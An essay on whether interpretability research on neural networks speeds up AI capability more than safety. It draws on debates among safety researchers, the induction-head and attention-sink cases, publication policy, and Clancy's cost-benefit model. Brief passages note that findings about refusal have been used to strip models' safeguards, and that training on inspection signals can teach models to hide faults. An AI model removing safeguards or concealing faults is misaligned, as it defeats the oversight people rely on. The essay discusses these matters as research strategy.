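If nobody can foresee the benefits of understanding neural networks, the harms are unpredictable too. The history that defenders cite contains many examples of both. Polanyi's example of an unforeseen use was the atomic bomb. Potts ends *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by encouraging his colleagues with a list of fields once thought irrelevant, starting with theoretical physics, "until the atomic bomb".

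The physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote a popular online textbook on neural networks, came to doubt whether he should have worked on AI, and considered taking the book offline. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that deeper understanding leads to more powerful technology, which makes individuals and small groups more able to help and to destroy. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry. Someone who didn't know the physics would have thought it absurd that this could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the bomb would never go off.

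The objection shows only that unpredictability gives no reason to expect the benefits of interpretability to outweigh its harms, because a funder who counts unknown benefits must count unknown harms too. This is awkward for Ngo, who called interpretability robustly good in the discussion of Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement. He worried that engineering work on safety could easily have harmful effects. Shah replied that almost any action might, even a donation to a malaria charity, and that people should judge actions by their expected effect. He put at least a 10 per cent chance on any part of AI safety making things worse, including the part Ngo calls science, though he thought science was less likely to do so.

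### Curiosity and the origins of deep learning

In the same discussion, a reader raised the sharpest version of the objection by asking Ngo whether curiosity had caused the trouble with AI in the first place. The reader was almost certainly Wei Dai, who published one of the first descriptions of a cryptocurrency in 1998 and began arguing for a pause in AI development in 2004. He said that curiosity had driven most of his own work, and that some of it, such as his early interest in cryptocurrency, may have done more harm than good. He said he would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity.

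Ngo blamed deep learning, which he said had put the effort to understand cognition on hold. To test this explanation, he proposed finding out whether many researchers had avoided deep learning because it offered no insight into cognition. He suspected that they had, but he hadn't checked.

The history of neural networks gives Ngo's view less support. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the training method behind modern networks in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and he published much of this work in a collection about the "microstructure of cognition". Companies later scaled up the method to win benchmarks and sell products. Even if Ngo is right about what the field became, the method came from people motivated by curiosity, who had no control over who used it. Interpretability researchers would be handing their results to the same industry.

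Dai also worried that successful safety work could do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can see it, and are therefore unlikely to release a system until someone solves it. If a problem is illegible, they don't notice or understand it, so they may release the system anyway. Solving a legible problem may therefore remove the last visible reason to wait. For example, a tool that convincingly ruled out one sort of deception could bring forward the release of a model with a flaw nobody had thought to look for. This worry applies to all safety research, though, so it argues more for choosing problems carefully than against interpretability.

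### How better theory speeds up building

In 2019 Evan Hubinger wrote up Olah's views on safety, and a reader responded with a simple account of how understanding could backfire. In this account, researchers range from theorists, who explain how systems work, to experimenters, who combine some theory with a lot of trial and error. Better theory helps everyone understand today's best models, but it also helps experimenters rule out designs that aren't worth trying. They then find better designs sooner, and because they still rely on trial and error, nobody understands the new designs.

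Suppose an engineer has 200 ideas for improving a model, 10 of them good, and needs a week to test each. She will find a good one after

$$\frac{200+1}{10+1} \approx 18 \text{ weeks}$$

on average. If a theory rules out 150 of the bad ideas, the wait falls to $51/11$, or less than 5 weeks. Now suppose that theorists need 10 weeks to explain each improvement. Before the theory, she made about three improvements a year and the theorists could explain them all. Afterwards she makes eleven a year, and they explain five. To keep up, they would need the same theory to cut their own work to under five weeks per improvement. The harm therefore depends on whether understanding speeds up building more than it speeds up further understanding, and the two could go either way.

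Another reader suggested distinguishing what a particular trained model has learned from why a particular design works well. The reader thought interpretability supplies the first kind of knowledge, which is good for safety, while the second mostly makes systems more capable. Olah answered that many people expect one to lead to the other. Researchers learn little more from most experiments than whether the error went up or down, and they could learn vastly more by looking inside the network. In InceptionV1, for instance, the units that detect three-dimensional curves all form in one place, so someone who wanted a model to understand curves better might add units there.

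While Olah spent a lot of time working that out, other people added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. He took this as a reason not to worry yet about the effect on capabilities, because interpretability would have to improve enormously before it could compete with trial and error. He also expected big benefits from interpretability before it sped up capabilities.

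But he had asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to tell them how to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow quickly once it could do that, but that it would then also start adding to capability, which safety researchers have reason to fear.

### The case for designing systems deliberately

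Olah accepted that his work would probably speed up AI somewhat, but argued that a safety benefit would compensate for this. Engineers now build models by trial and error, keeping whatever scores well. If they could see why a model works, they might design the next one deliberately, and would then know much more about how it could fail.

He also expected a change in attitude. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood might not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once she has seen an engineer calculate the loads, she will notice when a bridge is built without that calculation. If partial understanding became normal in AI, people might start to be alarmed by what they still didn't understand.

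Olah expected interpretability to do more good than harm whether or not deliberate design beats trial and error. If it does, AI would advance faster, but by a method that makes systems easier to align. If it doesn't, interpretability would add little to capability, and people could still use it to inspect finished models.

The argument doesn't address one reader's objection that blind trial and error might be unable to produce very powerful AI, while engineers with a moderate understanding might be able to build it but not make it reliable. Hubinger replied that evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, so understanding probably isn't required. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because evolution took billions of years, and the question here is whether understanding would bring the danger even five years closer.

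Another reader distrusted the objection because it needs so many assumptions. In nearly every field of engineering, people who understand what they are building get more useful and better-behaved results, so anyone who claims that a little understanding is worse than none has to explain why AI is different. The reader added that if the claim were true, researchers should either study networks in secret or learn as fast as possible and hope to skip the dangerous stage. The reader has a fair point about the burden of proof, but also thought the optimistic view would fit poorly if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, which is one of the main things safety researchers fear.

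Goodfire now sells a version of Olah's idea under the name "intentional design". In an essay, it compares current training to steering a bus by a fogged-up rear-view mirror, and proposes using interpretability to steer training. This method would almost certainly also help AI developers build better products. Training on the signals that people use to inspect models also risks teaching the models to hide their faults.

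### Cases where understanding improved models

The best example Olah could find of his own approach improving performance was a 2016 explanation of the chequerboard patterns that spoiled computer-generated images. The layers that enlarge an image produce overlapping patches. If each patch is three pixels wide and starts two pixels after the last, patches cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once. In two dimensions this produces a chequerboard. The remedy was to enlarge the image by ordinary resizing and then apply a normal layer. Olah remarked that this helped models do what people intended more than it raised a benchmark score. The researchers found the cause in the design of the layers, which people had chosen, without having to decipher any weights.

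The induction head is a stronger case, because researchers found it by studying trained networks. Anthropic published its main study of induction heads in March 2022. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues were trying to improve state space models, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text as they process it. Ordinary language models use attention, which compares each word with every earlier one, so a text of 10,000 words needs about 50 million comparisons. State space models avoid these comparisons, but they were noticeably worse at language.

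To find out why, Fu and colleagues used the work on induction heads to design two small tests. In one, the model had to continue a repeated pattern, and in the other, it had to recall which item had followed a given key earlier in the text.

| Model | Continuing a pattern | Recalling a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D, an existing state space model | 36% | 86% |
| Gated state spaces, another | 7% | 78% |
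| Attention | 100% | 100% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |

H3 was their solution. It makes three versions of the input, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them as

$$\text{output} = Q \odot S_2\big(S_1(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are state space layers. If the text contains "A B", $S_1$ holds on to A for one step, and multiplying by $V$ records that B came after it. $S_2$ carries that record forward. When A appears again, multiplying by $Q$ brings out B. On a large collection of web text, H3 came close to an ordinary model of similar size, and a hybrid with just two attention layers beat it.

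Engineers already knew that state space models were worse at language, and the interpretability finding about induction heads suggested which ability they lacked. A related study in 2023 estimated that 82 per cent of the gap between attention and one family of alternatives that need less computation came from recalling earlier text. But the mathematics of state space models came from control theory, and, as Charbel-Raphaël had pointed out, someone could have tested copying without knowing about any circuit. The benefit also went almost entirely to capability. Mamba, a successor to H3 that its designers tested on the same induction task, became popular enough for IBM to combine its layers with attention in models it released in 2025. Knowledge about attention heads doesn't directly explain a network that has replaced most of its attention, as the reader of Olah's views had predicted.

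Attention sinks are a case where little beyond the finding itself was needed to produce a benefit. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens (words or pieces of words), and the shares must add up to one. When nothing earlier is relevant, the head still has to put its attention somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are.

This causes trouble when a model generates text continuously. To save memory, a developer might keep only the latest 1,024 tokens, but the model's predictions become very poor once the first tokens are gone. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed this in 2023 by measuring the perplexity of Meta's Llama 2 on a long text. Perplexity is roughly the number of next words a model is choosing between. It was 5,158 with only the latest tokens, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first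 four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Keeping the first four let models run stably over four million tokens without retraining, though they still could not use text that had dropped out of the window.

Designers then changed attention itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, let each head attend to nothing by adding a learned amount $b$ to the total:

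$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{b + \sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is the relevance score of token $i$ and $w_i$ its share. If three tokens all score $-3$, ordinary attention gives each a third. With $b = 1$ each gets about 4 per cent, and the remaining 87 per cent goes nowhere. OpenAI's description of the models cites the work on attention sinks.

The Chinese company Alibaba found a similar solution mostly by experiment. Its Qwen team compared about thirty ways of adding gates to attention and found one that improved its models and also removed the sinks. The team used it in Qwen3-Next in September 2025. Analysis explained much of why it worked, but only after the experiments had identified it. Most leading companies no longer publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell how many of the strongest models of 2026 use either method.

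People have also used findings about how models refuse requests to remove those models' safeguards.

These cases are too few and too famous to give a ratio of benefits to harms, but they show that useful findings can reach engineers quickly. Fu and colleagues turned induction heads into a better design in less than a year, whereas probes took a decade to become monitors. Engineers have an advantage because benchmarks give them quick feedback.

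### Whether to publish

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, both safety researchers, asked whether interpretability researchers should publish their work. They thought the answer depends on how much a given finding helps alignment compared with how easily others could use it to build stronger systems. They recommended publishing a finding widely if it has little potential to improve capabilities, and first showing it only to a few trusted people and organisations if it has a lot.

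Publishing helps safety because outsiders catch mistakes, new researchers join, and people at other companies can use the results to check their own models. Keeping results secret means losing these benefits for certain to avoid a harm that may not happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported interpretability research but argued that researchers should keep their results private if they begin to understand AI well enough to advance the frontier.

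The recommendation requires someone to estimate how a finding will be used before releasing it, but according to the general-science argument, nobody can do this for the most important findings. A reviewer in early 2022 might easily have judged the study of induction heads harmless. Anyone who accepts Ngo's premise should therefore expect such a review to miss the largest dangers, though it could still stop the obvious ones.

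The debate has continued without much new evidence. In January 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI told Bill Gates that the little people do understand about these models had been very helpful in improving them. In response, a reader on a safety forum asked whether understanding networks better helps safety more than capability in general. Another replied that people had often argued the reverse, and suspected that interpretability researchers resisted the argument because they were curious about capabilities and didn't want to admit it. Critics' motives could be questioned just as easily, for example by saying that they enjoy feeling responsible.

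A mathematician who wants a rigorous theory of neural networks agreed that work on how they function can hardly be divided into safety and capability. He still thought slow academic work was worth doing, because people who expect AI soon and people who want better products both neglect it. His argument is reasonable if he's right about the neglect, but it would no longer hold once the theory worked well enough for companies to want it.

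Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Such a policy protects a company's lead while its own engineers can still use the findings. Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to slow the use of dangerous findings, but commercial secrecy mainly affects who uses them first.

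### Clancy's calculation

The economist Matt Clancy, who oversaw grants for innovation policy at Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify a similar problem for science as a whole. Economists of innovation usually assume that faster science is good. Clancy imagined that better ways of choosing grants made science 10 per cent faster, so that after ten years it was a year ahead. If a cheap method for engineering pandemics was due in year ten, it would then arrive in year nine, and the world would be exposed to it for an extra year.

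Clancy's model weighs two effects of an extra year of science. The extra year makes people richer and healthier, but only after about twenty years, because discoveries take that long to become technology. It also starts the "time of perils", when dangerous biotechnology is widely available, a year earlier. Clancy took the size of the danger from a large tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of engineered pandemics. He discounts future benefits and harms by 2 per cent a year because he assumes a one-in-fifty chance each year that the world changes so much, for example through transformative AI or a catastrophe, that past trends no longer help predict it. The discount doesn't mean he thinks future people matter less.

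Leaving aside the danger of engineered pandemics, Clancy estimated that a dollar spent on science brings about $70 worth of benefits. As a check, he asked whether forty years of progress had made his own life 20 to 30 per cent better, and decided that it plausibly had. Accounting for engineered pandemics doesn't overturn this result unless they might end civilisation. In that case, whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on whose forecast one believes and how much one cares about the distant future.

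A stripped-down version shows why. Clancy's check implies that a year of progress makes life about 0.5 per cent better. Starting in twenty years and discounted at 2 per cent, that adds up to

$$0.005 \times \frac{0.98^{20}}{0.02} \approx 0.17$$

of a year of good life for each person. At the same discount rate, the whole future is worth 50 years, so bringing the perils forward by a year is worthwhile if the chance of losing everything in that year is below $0.17/50$, or about one in 300. If someone values the future at 10,000 years instead, the chance has to be below about one in 60,000. The benefits are the same in both cases.

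Clancy hoped that faster science might also make the perils less deadly, but ended up fairly pessimistic. He assumed that an extra year of science reduced the danger by about as much as a year of ordinary science reduces deaths from all causes, and found that this hardly changed the result. Researchers can turn to a new problem quickly, as they did when one paper in twenty dealt with COVID-19, but solutions may take decades. He also put the odds at about even that it's already too late to delay the perils, because the dangerous knowledge may already exist. In that case faster science would do no extra harm.

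Interpretability researchers work on the dangerous technology itself, so they could reduce the risk much more than science in general, which is Clancy's subject. Suppose that a dangerous period will last 20 years, with the same small risk each year, and that some research makes it begin one year sooner. The research breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by $1/21$, or about 5 per cent. If it brings the danger forward by only a month, it needs to cut the risk by only 0.4 per cent. These figures ignore every other benefit. If Olah is right that AI is built mostly by trial and error, the acceleration will be small, and even modest safety gains would justify the research. If interpretability became what the researchers Olah interviewed were asking for, the calculation would no longer favour it.

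### What would tilt the benefits towards safety

Whether the benefits go to safety or to capability depends partly on who holds the results. Most of the strongest models belong to a few companies, so when a discovery is made inside one of them, people who build models learn of it before anyone whose job is to check them. That would change if outside auditors had access to the models, or if a company had a large enough lead to hold back. Olah hoped that a leading group might for a while use what he called microscope AI, training a network on data and reading out what it had learned without letting it act. He accepted that agents, which act for themselves, would probably be more competitive. Nielsen warns that even a perfectly obedient AI system could do terrible damage on behalf of a murderous cult.

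The choice of research questions also affects whether safety or capability benefits. A commenter on a discussion of interpretability thought that making networks cheaper to run requires a different level of understanding from predicting how they behave in new situations. If that's right, researchers can favour safety by studying goals, deception and behaviour during tests, and leaving aside why one design trains faster than another. Potts recommends nearly the opposite in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He wants the field to have more successes at improving models and to diversify away from AI safety. This would help it win over sceptical colleagues, but more of its unexpected benefits would go to capability.

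Some knowledge may also be more useful for checking a model than for building one. Anthropic's steering against test recognition helped people find out how a finished model behaves, and it's hard to see how anyone could use it to make a model much more capable. Knowledge of attention sinks, by contrast, is more useful for building models. But the two uses overlap, since engineers can also use a tool that finds faults to decide what to fix, and they may fix only the faults that are embarrassing or unprofitable. The order in which things are developed can matter as much as what is learned. Nielsen points out that a missile defence that exists before missiles spread leads to a different world from one that comes afterwards. Similarly, a good method of inspection is most useful if it exists before the systems it has to inspect.

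A researcher who relies on any of these considerations is offering a partial theory of impact, which others can dispute. She might say that auditors will get her results before competitors do, that she studies deception because developers can't test for it from outside, or that her method reveals faults without suggesting designs. She doesn't have to name the eventual tool, so Ngo's point about breakthroughs still holds. But without such a reason, the unforeseen uses of her work are as likely to help the people building the next model as to help those trying to make it safe.
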